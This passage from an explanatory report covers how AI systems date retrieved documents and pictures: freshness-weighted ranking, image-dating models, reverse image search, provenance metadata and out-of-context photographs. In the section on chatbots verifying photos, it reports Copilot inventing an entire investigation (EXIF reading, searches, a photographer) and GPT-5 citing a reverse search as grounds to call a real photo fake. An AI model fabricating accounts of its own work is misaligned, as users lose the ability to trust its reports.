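No choice of *α* and *h* can get both questions right, because the formula receives the same numbers for both. One remedy is to find the study guide's original date, which would lower its score to about 0.53 with the 14-day half-life and put the explanation first. Another is to use a short half-life for politics and a long one for law. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) applies this idea to medical records, where a blood pressure reading goes out of date much faster than a genetic test result.

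Some systems multiply similarity by freshness instead of adding the two. This penalises old pages much more heavily, because a page with almost no freshness gets a score near zero however relevant it is. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO*, give an example with ten documents and a freshness half-life of 30 days. The most relevant document is 55 days old, and it ranks third with addition but ninth with multiplication. They recommend addition when older documents that match the query well should still be able to rank highly.

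Grofsky tested the additive formula on 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities, using five queries such as "latest SQL injection vulnerabilities". Ranking by similarity alone never put the newest relevant item in the top ten. The formula did so for two queries with the default settings and for three when freshness had more weight (*α* = 0.3). But the share of relevant items in the top ten fell from 84% with similarity alone to 76% with the default settings and 68% with the higher freshness weight.

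For four of the five queries, the newest relevant item wasn't among the 50 most similar. A system that reranks only the 50 best matches would have missed it, so freshness has to affect which pages the search first retrieves. Five queries are too few for a reliable estimate, and the settings don't carry over well. The default settings never found the newest event in a large log of computer logins.

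### How much recency reranking helps

Ahmed and colleagues tested a reranker on questions that each had one current and two outdated documents. The reranker gave equal weight to a document's similarity and its year, and added a small bonus for wording about replaced guidance. Years were scaled from 0 for the oldest in the collection to 1 for the newest.

With accurate dates, the reranker reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on medical and legal questions. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant. The largest was from 64% to 54%, for Qwen on law, but poisoning stayed above 50% in all four cases. Without dates, the results ranged from a 4-point reduction to a slight increase, and none was significant. With wrong dates, the reranker never selected the current document in any field, which was worse than ranking by similarity alone.

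### Live questions with changing answers

In real searches, most errors seem to happen after the model has found the right page. Hu and colleagues collected 144 questions whose answers typically change over days or weeks. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on these questions from 48.6% to 70.1%, the highest of any model tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%.

To find the cause of each failure, the researchers checked whether the search had returned the information needed and, if it hadn't, whether the query was at fault. They then gave the model only the correct pages, and if it succeeded, they added the distracting ones back. Mistakes in reading or answering contributed to 89% of GPT-5.4's failures and all of Gemini's. Problems with the query or retrieval contributed to 28% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23% of Gemini's. Some failures had both causes.

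The answer key had gone out of date too. Of the errors the researchers found in it, 76% were answers that had changed since the key was written. The accuracy figures therefore understate how well the models did. They also don't cover models released in autumn 2026.

A second test used fixed sets of documents, so that changes on the web couldn't affect the results. It included old pages with their dates changed to look new, and false pages that a language model had written by altering names in correct ones. GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy fell as the distractions became more varied:

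| Documents supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct documents only | 70.8% |
| With outdated documents added | 64.6% |
| With outdated and irrelevant documents, many of the latter newer than the correct ones | 55.6% |
| With redated and false documents as well | 43.1% |
| The same, with website addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated documents did much less harm here than in the study by Ahmed and colleagues, probably because the correct, newer document was also present. The redated pages remove that advantage. The test adds the redated pages and the false pages at the same time, so it can't show how much harm each does.

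Reranking by similarity and date slightly lowered GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy, to 62.5% with only outdated documents added and 40.3% with redated and false ones. It worked better to have a reasoning model judge whether each document was relevant, reliable and met the question's requirements before the final answer. This raised accuracy on the set with redated and false documents from 43.1% to 57.6% when website addresses were visible. Accuracy was only 43.1% when the addresses were hidden, so much of the benefit depended on knowing where a page came from.

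## Estimating a date from the picture alone

Users often give a chatbot a picture with no caption, or with one they don't trust, so the model has to estimate the date from what the picture shows. In *Can Vision-Language Models be a Good Guesser?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) selected 6,296 photographs from 1826 to 2021 that contained clues a person could use, such as buildings, clothing, written language, social events, and the colour and quality of the image. Most such clues show the earliest date a picture could have been taken, but not the latest.

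### The earliest possible date

A street photograph that includes a car launched in 2015 can't be from 2014, but someone could have taken it in 2026. If the things in a picture first appeared in years *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, the capture date *c* must satisfy

*c* ≥ max(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ).

Only the newest object matters, so a 1970s lamp post next to the car adds nothing. Few clues also set a latest date:

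| Clue | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Car or phone | Launch of the model | Usually none |
| Building | Construction | Demolition, if it has happened |
| Sign or poster | When it went up | When it came down |
| Clothing | Roughly when the fashion began | Uncertain, because people keep old clothes |
| Image quality | When cameras could first produce such an image | None, because software can make a new picture look old |
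| Known person | Birth year plus the youngest age they could be | Birth year plus the oldest age they could be |
| Season | None, but it rules out part of every year | None |

Things missing from a picture can also suggest a latest date. Suppose 60% of the cars on a street in 2026 are models launched after 2015. One older model in a photograph is weak evidence of an earlier date, because 40% of the cars on that street in 2026 are also older models. If the photograph shows ten cars and all are older models, the chance of that in 2026 is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, unless the cars are there together for a reason, such as a vintage car show. This method doesn't help with a close-up like the Dawwas photograph, which shows too few objects.

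The apparent age of a known person in a picture gives both an earliest and a latest likely date. Paplhám and Franc (2025), in *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation*, add the person's apparent age to their birth year, so a picture of someone born in 1970 who looks about 50 is probably from around 2020. Several known faces narrow the range, because one date has to fit all their ages. On film stills with at least two known faces, this method worked better than a model trained to date the whole image. But it depends on identifying the person correctly. When Grok mistook Mariam Dawwas for Amal Hussain, it also got the year wrong.

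The season shown in a picture can disprove a claim that the picture is new. If trees in London are in full leaf, the picture wasn't taken in December, though it could be from any recent summer. Seasons depend on location (July is winter in Argentina), so *GT-Loc* (Shatwell, Dave and colleagues, 2025) estimates the month, hour and location together. Commercial models are not very good at identifying the season or month. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,455 photographs from 80 countries. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, getting the season right for 66% and the month for 48%. The newer GPT-5.2 got 47% and 19%. Geology and geography graduates got 87% of the seasons right but only 46% of the months.

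To use an earliest possible date, a model has to notice the newest object and then reject any earlier date. Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the two steps separately in *AnachroBench*. They used an image model to insert things that became common only after 1930, such as golf carts and helicopters, into 1,600 photographs from 1870 to 1929. They then asked models whether the object was in the picture and whether the scene was consistent with the stated country and period. When the models had noticed the object in an edited picture, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the period 91% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 81%, GPT-4o 74% and Llama-3.2-11B 23%. Human testers rejected it 89% of the time.

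Models did worse with mundane objects. On average, the 18 models noticed more than 90% of both traffic cones and helicopters, but then rejected the period for only 20% of the cones, compared with 60% of the helicopters. GPT-4o judged both pictures correctly in only 11% of 84 especially hard pairs of original and edited pictures. When the prompt named the object and said when it had appeared, the share rose to 93%. GPT-4o can evidently compare the dates, but it's unclear whether it helped to supply the date or to draw attention to the object. Adding the same information to the prompt made no difference to Llama.

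### Comparing a picture with phrases for each year

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, and later models of the same type can date a picture without writing any text. They have one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Training on captioned pictures from the web adjusts both encoders so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. Some captions mention dates ("a vintage car from the 1960s"), so the embeddings come to reflect what things from different periods look like.

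Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025), in *A Matter of Time*, use this to date objects:

1. Write the same phrase for every candidate year, such as "Was built in the year 1965". They used the 325 years from 1700 to 2024.
2. Turn each phrase into an embedding with the text encoder.
3. Turn the picture into an embedding with the image encoder.
4. Multiply the picture's numbers by the matching numbers for each phrase and add up the results. This sum, the dot product, is higher for embeddings that are more alike.
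5. Choose the year with the highest sum.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and a picture of a car had the embedding (0.6, 0.8). If the phrase for 1965 had the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and the phrase for 2015 had (0, 1), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results would give 0.96 for 1965 and 0.80 for 2015, so the answer would be 1965. The method always produces a year, even when the picture shows little that could date it, such as the open sea.

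CLIP's accuracy depends heavily on the wording of the phrase. Its answers were wrong by 48 years on average when the phrase was only the number of the year, but by less than nine years when it included "Was built in the year".

Tekaya and colleagues tested 37 models on TIME10k, a collection of 10,091 images of objects with the year each object was introduced, mostly taken from Wikipedia's categories. The best model, a version of EVA-CLIP, had an average error of 6.2 years, and the worst was wrong by 145 years. The best model's error was less than three years for cars and mobile phones, but 18 years for ships and 33 for musical instruments. Cars and phones make up 87% of the collection, so the overall average is a poor guide to accuracy on other objects.

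### The timeline method

The method above treats each year as unrelated to the years around it. Tekaya and colleagues found that the embeddings of the year phrases lie roughly in chronological order along a curved path. They reduced each embedding to a single number, without using the order of the years, and ranked the years by that number. The ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the true order for CLIP and 0.92 for EVA-CLIP, where 1 is a perfect match.

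The researchers then used this path as a timeline by fitting a smooth curve to the year embeddings. To date a picture, they found the point on the curve closest to the picture's embedding and took the nearest year as its date. About 13 dimensions held most of the information about dates, while a typical full embedding has at least 512.

The timeline dated pictures about as well as the simpler method. The best version reduced CLIP's average error from 9.5 to 8.8 years, while a smaller EVA-CLIP model's error rose from 7.7 to 7.8. The timelines put the years in almost perfect order (a correlation of 0.99), but this is partly because the curve's control points were already sorted by year.

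Both methods estimate when an object first appeared, which can be long before the photo was taken. In TIME10k, the correct answer for a car introduced in 1965 is 1965, even if someone photographed it at a show in 2026. That answer is a good earliest possible date for the photo, but treating it as the capture date would make the photo seem 61 years older than it is.

### The bias toward early dates

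An older study, *Blind Dates* (Barancová, Wevers and van Noord, 2023), did test capture dates, using 39,866 press photographs from 1950 to 1999, nearly all of them black-and-white. It used an open version of CLIP to compare a fifth of these with the phrase "a photograph from the year" followed by each candidate year. The answers were wrong by 15.8 years on average and tended to be too early. If the photographs were spread evenly over the fifty years, always answering 1975 would give an average error of only 12.5 years.

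Barancová and colleagues suspected that the model associated black-and-white pictures with the past. When they added colour with software, the average error fell to 13.2 years and the estimates tended to be slightly too late. The estimate for one photograph from 1999 moved from 1952 to the correct year. But adding colour didn't always make the estimate later, since the estimate for a photograph from 1952 moved from 1999 to 1954.

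A small amount of training removed the bias. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the year from the image embeddings alone, and its error was 6.7 years for the original pictures and 6.8 for the colourised ones. The embeddings therefore contained more information about dates than the year phrases had revealed. The error was about 1.7 years lower for pictures with people than for those without, possibly because clothes and hairstyles change. Errors were also smaller for pictures with buses and cars, but larger for those with bicycles, boats and trains.

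The wording of a test can encourage a model to rely on colour. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best version of CLIP sorted photographs into four broad periods with 79% accuracy, better than 12 human testers. But the phrases it compared with each picture named a period and also described the image as black-and-white or colour, so part of its success may have come from colour.

### Testing the colour shortcut

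Zhou, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Time*, isolated the effect of colour in newer models. They showed each model 1,200 pairs of colour photographs and asked which one in each pair was older, so guessing would be right half the time. Then they repeated the test twice, first with only the older photograph in greyscale and then with only the newer one.

| Model | Both in colour | Older one in grey | Newer one in grey |
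|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 86% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 78% | 88% | 56% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65% | 91% | 25% |

InternVL looks like the best of the four models when the older photograph is grey, but it does far worse than guessing when the newer one is grey. A model that always called the grey photograph older would score 100% in the first test and 0% in the second, averaging 50%. InternVL averages 58%, GPT-5.2 72% and Gemini 83%, so InternVL relies mostly on colour, while Gemini relies on it much less.

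When Zhou and colleagues told five open models to consider whether their answer would change if the colours were swapped, the average gap between the two grey tests shrank from 49 to 28 percentage points. The remaining gap was 8 points for pictures of electronics and 38 for sports, probably because phones and computers change in appearance more than football matches do. Anyone can remove the colour from a photograph in seconds, so it is easy to mislead a model that relies on colour into dating a new picture as old.

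### How well commercial models estimate the year

Zhou and colleagues also asked models for the exact year of 1,028 colour photographs taken between 1952 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 56% of them, with an average error of 1.9 years. GPT-5.2 was right for 41%, with an average error of 3.6 years. Always answering 2012 would give an average error of 9.9 years, so both models get a lot of information from the pictures.

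These photographs were easier to date than many that users ask about. The researchers started with 2,077 and removed about half, including scenes without useful clues, such as a hillside neighbourhood that had looked the same for decades. Many of the remaining photographs show famous events or products, including Olympic ceremonies and the iPhone 17. A model that recognises the opening of the Beijing Olympics can give the year from memory. However, the researchers also removed pictures with a visible year, which would have been the easiest to date.

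*GTPred* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026) tested commercial models without internet access on 370 photographs from a guessing game, covering more than 120 years. A single-year answer scores 1 if it is exact and less the further it is from the correct year. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.88, GPT-5.1 0.73 and Grok-4.1 0.61. The newest models of late 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, don't appear in any of these comparisons.

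Models also seem to remember some dates and work out others from the picture. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested how well models could tell when a building was constructed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 24% on buildings whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 100 views and 58% on those with more than 100,000. The gap is probably due to recall rather than famous buildings having styles that are easier to date, because a version of CLIP trained for this task scored lower on famous buildings than on obscure ones. Recall is little help with a new photograph of an ordinary street.

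### Why the newest pictures are the hardest

Suppose that in December 2026 a user shows a model a photograph of someone holding an iPhone 17, which went on sale in September 2025. If nothing else in the scene narrows the date, the most precise answer the picture supports is "between September 2025 and now." A model can learn to give a range like this instead of a single year. To check a claim that the photograph shows yesterday's protest, the model would need evidence from outside the picture, such as a news article about the event.

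Even an average error of two years, which is good for a collection covering seven decades, is far too large for judging whether a picture is current. The error on recent pictures could also be larger without changing the average much, since only 121 of the 1,028 photographs in *Seeing Time* are from 2022 or later.

A model may not recognise new things in a recent picture. If its training data end in June 2026, they contain no photographs of a phone first shown that September, so the model will probably mistake it for the previous version. Its estimate of the picture's earliest possible date will then be about a year too early. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) found that misidentification is a common problem even when the object is not too new for the training data. When four reasoning models had to identify something in a picture and then recall a fact about it, 76% of their wrong answers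 came from misidentifying it.

People who became known after the cutoff cause the same difficulty, because a model can only match them with faces from its training data. Grok may have done this with Mariam Dawwas.

Pictures from years with few examples in the training data are also harder to date. Paplhám and Franc found that the model they trained on whole film stills made its largest errors on those years. A chatbot's training data probably has few pictures from the months just before its cutoff. The film-still model also had an average error of 5.4 years when it had no known faces to use, compared with 3.3 years when it had at least one.

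The year-phrase method has a more rigid limit because it can only choose from a fixed list of years. Tekaya and colleagues stopped their list at 2024, so a car launched in 2026 would be dated at least two years too early. Adding later years wouldn't solve this, because CLIP's training data contains no cars from 2026 and the model can't have learned what they look like. Even within the list's range, some of the largest errors were for recent years.

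Written dates are an exception, because a model doesn't need recent training to read them. If a photograph shows a poster for a concert in March 2026, even a model whose training data end in 2024 can infer that the photograph was taken near or after that month. But the model also has to know today's date, or it may dismiss the photograph as a fake, as Gemini 3 did with Karpathy's pictures.

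## Finding earlier copies of a picture or video

The clues in a picture usually set only its earliest possible date. An older copy online can set the latest one.

Fact-checkers rely heavily on finding earlier copies of a picture. For *"Image, Tell me your story!"* (2024), Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych collected 1,676 pictures that organisations in India, Kenya and South Sudan had investigated. Of the published fact-checks, 86% mentioned reverse image search, while only 2% mentioned working out the location from details in the picture.

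### From a picture to a list of pages

A reverse image search takes four steps:

1. *Index.* A crawler collects pictures from web pages. The search engine converts each picture into a numerical code and stores it with the address of the page.
2. *Encode.* When someone submits a picture, the engine converts it in the same way.
3. *Match.* The engine looks for the stored codes that are closest to the new one.
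4. *List.* It returns the pages that carry the matching pictures. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that gets up to 30 results from Google Lens, Google's image-search tool, each with a page address and a thumbnail of the match. The system ignores any other pictures on the page.

The code can be a fingerprint, which is designed to match copies of the same picture. The search engine TinEye uses fingerprints to find cropped, edited and resized copies, but it doesn't normally return a different photograph of the same subject.

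One simple kind of fingerprint, the difference hash, shrinks a picture to a small grid of grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right. A row with brightness values of 200, 180, 190 and 60 gets the code 1, 0, 1. Brightening the whole picture by 20 doesn't change the code. Two pictures match if their codes differ by only a few digits. Cropping shifts the whole grid, so finding cropped copies requires a more complex fingerprint.

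The code can also be an embedding, like those that CLIP produces. Two photographs of the same flooded street can have similar embeddings even if they were taken years apart. *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) counts a web picture as a match only if its similarity to the picture being checked is above 0.92, where 1 means identical embeddings, and as a different picture if the similarity is below 0.7. Anyone using a match to date a picture should first check that both are the same photograph.

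### Which date a match provides

A matching page may display its own date, and the search engine may have recorded when its crawler first found the picture. TinEye displays the crawler's date and can sort results from oldest to newest. In one of TinEye's examples, the crawler first found a photograph from 21 July 2008 on 31 October 2009, more than fifteen months later. That result would disprove a claim that the photograph shows an event from 2010, but not a false claim that it shows one from September 2009.

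The date on the page is often closer to the first publication, but it can be too early. If an editor adds a new picture to an article from 2019, the page date makes the picture look seven years older than it is. If the match is correct, the crawler's date can be too late but not too early, so it is a safer but looser limit on when the picture was first published.

Google has a similar feature called "About this image", which estimates when Google first saw the image or "visually similar images", according to Google's *Learn more about an image*. The date could therefore belong to a different picture.

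### Combining the earliest and latest dates

Suppose the visible clues in a picture give the earliest possible dates *a*₁, *a*₂, … and the copies found online have the dates *b*₁, *b*₂, …. The capture date *c* must then satisfy

max(*a*₁, *a*₂, …) ≤ *c* ≤ min(*b*₁, *b*₂, …).

For example, a street photograph shows a poster that went up in February 2023, and the earliest copy online is from 14 June 2024, so someone took the photograph between those dates. On 5 December 2026, it is between about two and a half and almost four years old, so it could show a protest from May 2024 but not one from last week.

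The picture is old if its minimum age is above the age limit *w* for the question, and current if its maximum age is below *w*. Otherwise, the dates are not enough to tell.

When a search finds no earlier copy, the latest possible date is today, so the photograph with the poster could be anywhere from brand new to almost four years old.

When the earliest possible date comes out later than the latest possible one, at least one of them is wrong. The model may have misread the poster, the web page may have the wrong date, or someone may have added the poster to an old photograph.

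### What an unsuccessful search means

Search engines miss many old pictures. TinEye doesn't usually index images from social media, because most platforms prohibit it. Other pictures may have been on someone's phone for years before appearing online.

Search engines can also give different results for the same picture. In *No Exact Matches Found*, Hunter (2026) searched for a photograph from Donetsk in eastern Ukraine. Google Lens reported no exact matches and suggested that the picture might be unique, but the Russian search engine Yandex found the same file in three sizes on several websites.

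In *NewsRECON*, Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues (2026) report that reverse image search returned no pages for 172 (27.6%) of the 624 pictures in 5Pils-OOC, a set of pictures that fact-checkers had found with false captions.

This figure can be used to estimate how likely a picture is to be old when a search finds nothing. If *p* is the share of incoming pictures that are old and *m* is the share of old pictures that the search misses, then

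P(old | no match) = *p* × *m* / (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose 500 of 1,000 incoming pictures are old. The search misses about 138 of the old pictures and finds no match for the 500 new ones. Of the 638 pictures without a match, about 22% are therefore old.

The result depends heavily on how many incoming pictures are old. The table also gives results for a higher miss rate, taken from a 2024 study by Tonglet and colleagues in which Google's search found usable pages for only 66.2% of the test pictures with known earlier copies. The researchers excluded articles by other fact-checkers and pages newer than the fact-check, neither of which a person checking a new claim would have.

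| Share of incoming pictures that are old | Chance that an unmatched picture is old (27.6% missed) | Chance that an unmatched picture is old (33.8% missed) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 8% |
| 50% | 22% | 25% |
| 80% | 52% | 57% |

The calculation assumes that new pictures never have matches, but several websites may publish a new picture within hours. If 30% of new pictures had matches, the 22% would rise to 28%, because fewer new pictures would lack a match.

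This estimate also assumes that every match for an old picture shows an earlier copy, but some matching pages have no date or are no older than the post in question. If a fifth of the old pictures with matches had only such matches, the chance that a picture without a known earlier copy is old would be 30% instead of 22%.

The miss rate may be too low, because the collection contains only pictures that fact-checkers managed to investigate, and pictures that nobody could trace are less likely to be in it. But using several search engines reduces misses. If a second engine independently missed the same share of old pictures, the two together would miss only 7.6%, and the 22% would fall to 7%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because search engines have some of the same gaps, such as social media.

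Developers can build this caution into a system's instructions. *EviScene* (2026) describes an AI agent that checks pictures under instructions to treat an unsuccessful search as showing only that the particular query found no match.

### Searching for video

A person or a program can look for earlier copies of a video by picking out keyframes, which are frames that represent the different shots, and running a reverse image search on each one. Journalists can do this with the Verification Plugin, a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. The plugin also compares pictures with a database of known fakes, according to *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026).

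Searching by frames often fails, though. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, tested it on 222 altered videos made from YouTube footage. They sent 16 evenly spaced frames from each video to Google Lens and kept the top ten results for each frame. These results, up to 160 per video, included the original for only 26% of the videos. Search engines often index a video's thumbnail or cover image but don't reliably index the frames inside it.

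Most of the vision-language models in the study did better by writing search terms based on the people, places and events they recognised in the video. They then looked at no more than six videos. GPT-5.5 found the original for 60% of the videos, Claude Opus 4.6 for 54% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 32%. The weakest model, Qwen3-VL-235B, found 23%.

These results may not apply to an ordinary old clip with a new caption. Some of the test videos had AI-generated faces or scenes, which could make their frames harder to match. Searching by words may also work better on the test's sports events and product reviews than on footage of an anonymous crowd.

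An earlier copy of one frame shows only that the part of the video containing that frame is old. One of the test videos combines footage of cycling races from the Tokyo and Paris Olympics. Finding a 2021 copy of the Tokyo footage wouldn't show when the rest was filmed.

### File metadata and signed records

Most cameras and phones add EXIF data to picture files. These hidden fields can include the date, time and place the picture was taken. Hunter points out that checking them may be all a fact-checker needs to do. But most social media platforms remove EXIF data from uploaded pictures, and a screenshot doesn't keep the original's data. A camera's clock can also be wrong, and anyone with the right software can change the date.

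C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, makes such changes easier to detect. A camera or editing program that supports it attaches a record of how it made or changed the file. It then uses a secret key to sign both the record and a code calculated from the file's contents. If someone later alters the picture or the record, the signature no longer matches.

Google's messaging app now displays these records for photos, videos and audio files, according to The News International's *Google Messages adds AI-detection to every chat photo* (2026).

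A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but the information in it can still be misleading. Someone could photograph a screen that displays an old picture, and the camera would sign the new file with today's date. If editing software created the record, the date may be when someone edited the picture, which shows only that the picture was taken no later than that. A missing record reveals little, because many cameras don't create one and a platform may remove it.

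### Chatbots that searched for words

Reverse image search is only useful if a chatbot runs it. In a 2025 test described in CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), the Tow Center gave seven models ten photographs of news events by photojournalists from well-known agencies. The models were two from OpenAI, plus Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The researchers asked whether each picture was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it.

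Only 14 of the 280 answers, or 5%, gave the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, but got all three right only slightly more than a quarter of the time. The models were best at identifying the place and worst at naming the photographer. The pictures were fairly easy to trace, since a fact-checker could have found the answers by following links from a reverse image search.

Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for those words, refining the search as they went, instead of looking for copies of the picture. This worked once for Perplexity, with a photograph of the Valencia floods that Alberto Saiz took on 30 October 2024. Perplexity detected a Spanish number plate, southern European buildings and muddy brown water. It used these clues to identify the flood, then searched for photographers who had covered it. It failed to fully identify any of the other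 nine pictures.

Grok identified many of the same clues in the Valencia picture but gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach". Since the other details suggested Europe, it concluded that the picture showed a flood in Venice, Italy. When models got the place wrong, they often got the date wrong too, because they based their later searches on that place.

The same words can also describe many different pictures. OpenAI's o4-mini-high confused a picture of a kitchen in Azgour, Morocco, after the September 2023 earthquake with one of a kitchen in Kharkiv, Ukraine, from the early weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022. The phrase "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. A fingerprint would probably have distinguished them easily.

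Misidentifying people caused further errors. Most of the models correctly placed a May 2025 photograph of Pope Leo XIV in the Vatican, but mistook him for Pope Francis or Benedict XVI and so dated the photograph to the wrong papacy.

Every model also described at least one of the real photographs as AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. The models often justified this by writing that no news organisation had published the picture. GPT-5 gave this reason for rejecting a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza, and wrote that "a thorough reverse search" had not found it. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of a fake, since search engines miss many authentic pictures, and there is no evidence at all if the chatbot reports a search it never ran.

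Copilot invented an entire investigation of a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar. It claimed to have read the EXIF data, although the researchers had uploaded a screenshot that contained none. It also claimed to have searched Google Lens, TinEye, Yandex and US copyright records. It concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025. A user therefore can't rely on a chatbot's description of its own search, but can check it by asking for links to the matching pages and opening them.

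Ten photographs are too few for a precise error rate, and the models are now more than a year old. With features for longer research, such as Deep Research, turned on, the models gave more answers but not necessarily more correct ones.

### Image search in newer assistants

Chatbots have gained better access to image search. In June 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT users search the web with an uploaded image, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT search with smarter answers and image search*. When the Tow Center tested GPT-5 that August, the model returned pages with the exact picture only some of the time.

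Backstory is an experimental tool from Google DeepMind for finding out where an online image comes from (Sud and Bregler, 2025, *Exploring the context of online images with Backstory*). In 2026, Google also began letting people upload several pictures to its main search box and ask questions about them, which are answered by AI Mode, its chatbot-style search (Google, *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation*).

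Microsoft also offers image search in Copilot. In its January 2026 guide, the company lists verification as one use but warns that obscure or low-quality pictures may lead to errors (Microsoft, 2026).

These features don't necessarily look for exact copies. In Hunter's test in September 2026, AI Mode confidently gave the wrong location for the Donetsk photograph. Google Lens still had a tab for exact matches, but Lens opened on a different tab. Hunter argues that image-search tools now tend to identify the scene before checking whether the same picture appears elsewhere. In November 2026, Schwartz reported in *Google Images Results With Lens To AI Mode* that the Lens button in Google's image results now leads to an AI-written answer.

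A description of the scene can help locate a new picture, but it is a poor substitute for a list of dated copies. None of the companies' announcements reports how often the assistant finds the earliest copy, so it is unclear how much better the newest models would do on the Tow Center's photographs.

Even when a search finds matching pages, a model can fail to work out the date. In the 2024 study by Tonglet and colleagues, the best system gave the exact date for 7.6% of the pictures and the right year for 19.8%. The models in that study included GPT-4, so current ones may do better.

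The later COVE system shows how much the text around a match can help. Its date score gives 100 for an exact answer, 50 for one a year off and 25 for one three years off. COVE averaged 48 on a sample of news photographs, but the score fell below 10 when Tonglet and colleagues removed the captions found through image search.

### Dating a picture from news articles

If no copy of a picture is online, there may still be articles about the event it shows. NewsRECON searches for these articles and uses their publication dates to estimate the picture's date. Tonglet and colleagues collected New York Times and Guardian articles published between 2010 and 2023. A language model removed those that didn't describe a visible event, such as reports on budget policy, which left 88,859 articles. For each of these, the model wrote up to five captions for pictures that might accompany it.

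The system then works like this:

1. Turn the picture and the captions into embeddings with a version of CLIP that the researchers trained for this task. Keep the articles whose captions are closest to the picture.
2. To find the place, score how well the picture fits the phrase "An image from", followed by each article's location. Multiply this by the score from the first step and rank the articles again.
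3. To find the date, group the articles that share a location and appeared within about two weeks of each other. A group needs at least three articles.
4. Score how well the picture fits a sentence giving each group's location and range of dates. Take the best article from the highest-ranked group and use its publication date.

Grouping articles by date helps because a major event usually produces several articles in a short time. If a picture of a flooded town resembles one article from 2014 and five from the same week in 2019, the 2019 group can be stronger evidence of the picture's date.

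NewsRECON rarely finds the exact date. Its first answer was right for 3.2% of the pictures in a test set from the New York Times. Five vision-language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave the exact date for 0.8% to 3.2% of the pictures when they had only the picture, and for 3.2% to 4.8% when they were also given the top three articles.

The improvement is larger on a combined score that gives partial credit for answers close to the right date and place. The articles raised this score by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Most of the gain came from better answers about the place, and the date score rose by only 2.0 to 6.9 points, depending on the model.

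Many of the articles are about the right place but the wrong event. For 23 of the 30 pictures in one sample, none of the top three articles matched the event. Irrelevant articles can also mislead a model. In another sample of 50 pictures, the articles helped Qwen2.5VL correct the location for five but led it to change a correct answer to a wrong one for six.

NewsRECON is most useful when reverse image search finds no pages, as happened for 172 of the 624 pictures in 5Pils-OOC. On those 172, Qwen2.5VL with the retrieved articles beat COVE's combined score by more than 8 points. COVE did better across the full set because it could use the pages that image search had found for the other pictures.

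NewsRECON's dates were most often right when its score was between 0.6 and 0.7, and less often right when the score was higher, so a high score doesn't mean that the date is reliable. It also can't find articles about an event that its collection doesn't cover. With articles that end in 2023, it would have to match a photograph of a 2026 flood to an earlier flood, and would date it too early. A system that checks current news would need to add new articles every day, and even then it would have few articles to match in the first hours after an event.

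## Authentic pictures with false dates

A photograph from 2020 shows a parade supporting the president in Amish Ohio. An experiment in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) paired it with a caption about 200,000 Amish voters registering to vote for Donald Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. The picture was unedited, but the caption placed it in the wrong state and the wrong election. Researchers use the term "out-of-context image" for an authentic image presented with a false date, place or event.

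### Why AI detectors miss these pictures

A detector of AI-generated images looks for traces left by an image generator or editing program. The Amish photograph has none, and its pixels are the same whether its caption is true or false, so the detector must give the same answer in both cases. On a test that shows every picture once with a true caption and once with a false one, a program that looks only at the picture gets exactly half the answers right, however good it is at spotting fakes.

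A "not AI-generated" result can even make things worse if a user takes it to mean that the caption is true.

Out-of-context images are also very common. They made up more than 40% of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers investigated in 2023, according to a survey that Tonglet and colleagues cite. For 2026, ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) sorted 3,876 claims that 49 fact-checking organisations had examined. About 2,370 of them concerned a picture, video or screenshot:

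| Type of visual claim | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Old picture or video in a new context | 603 | 25% |
| Other out-of-context picture or video | 521 | 22% |
| AI-generated image or video, or deepfake | 880 | 37% |
| Other, mostly edited pictures and fake screenshots | 369 | 16% |

Out-of-context material therefore still made up nearly half of the visual claims, and about a quarter of all visual claims reused old material. These shares are rough because ImageWhisperer found the claims with keyword searches that favoured English, included none from after May, and sorted them with one of Google's Gemini models.

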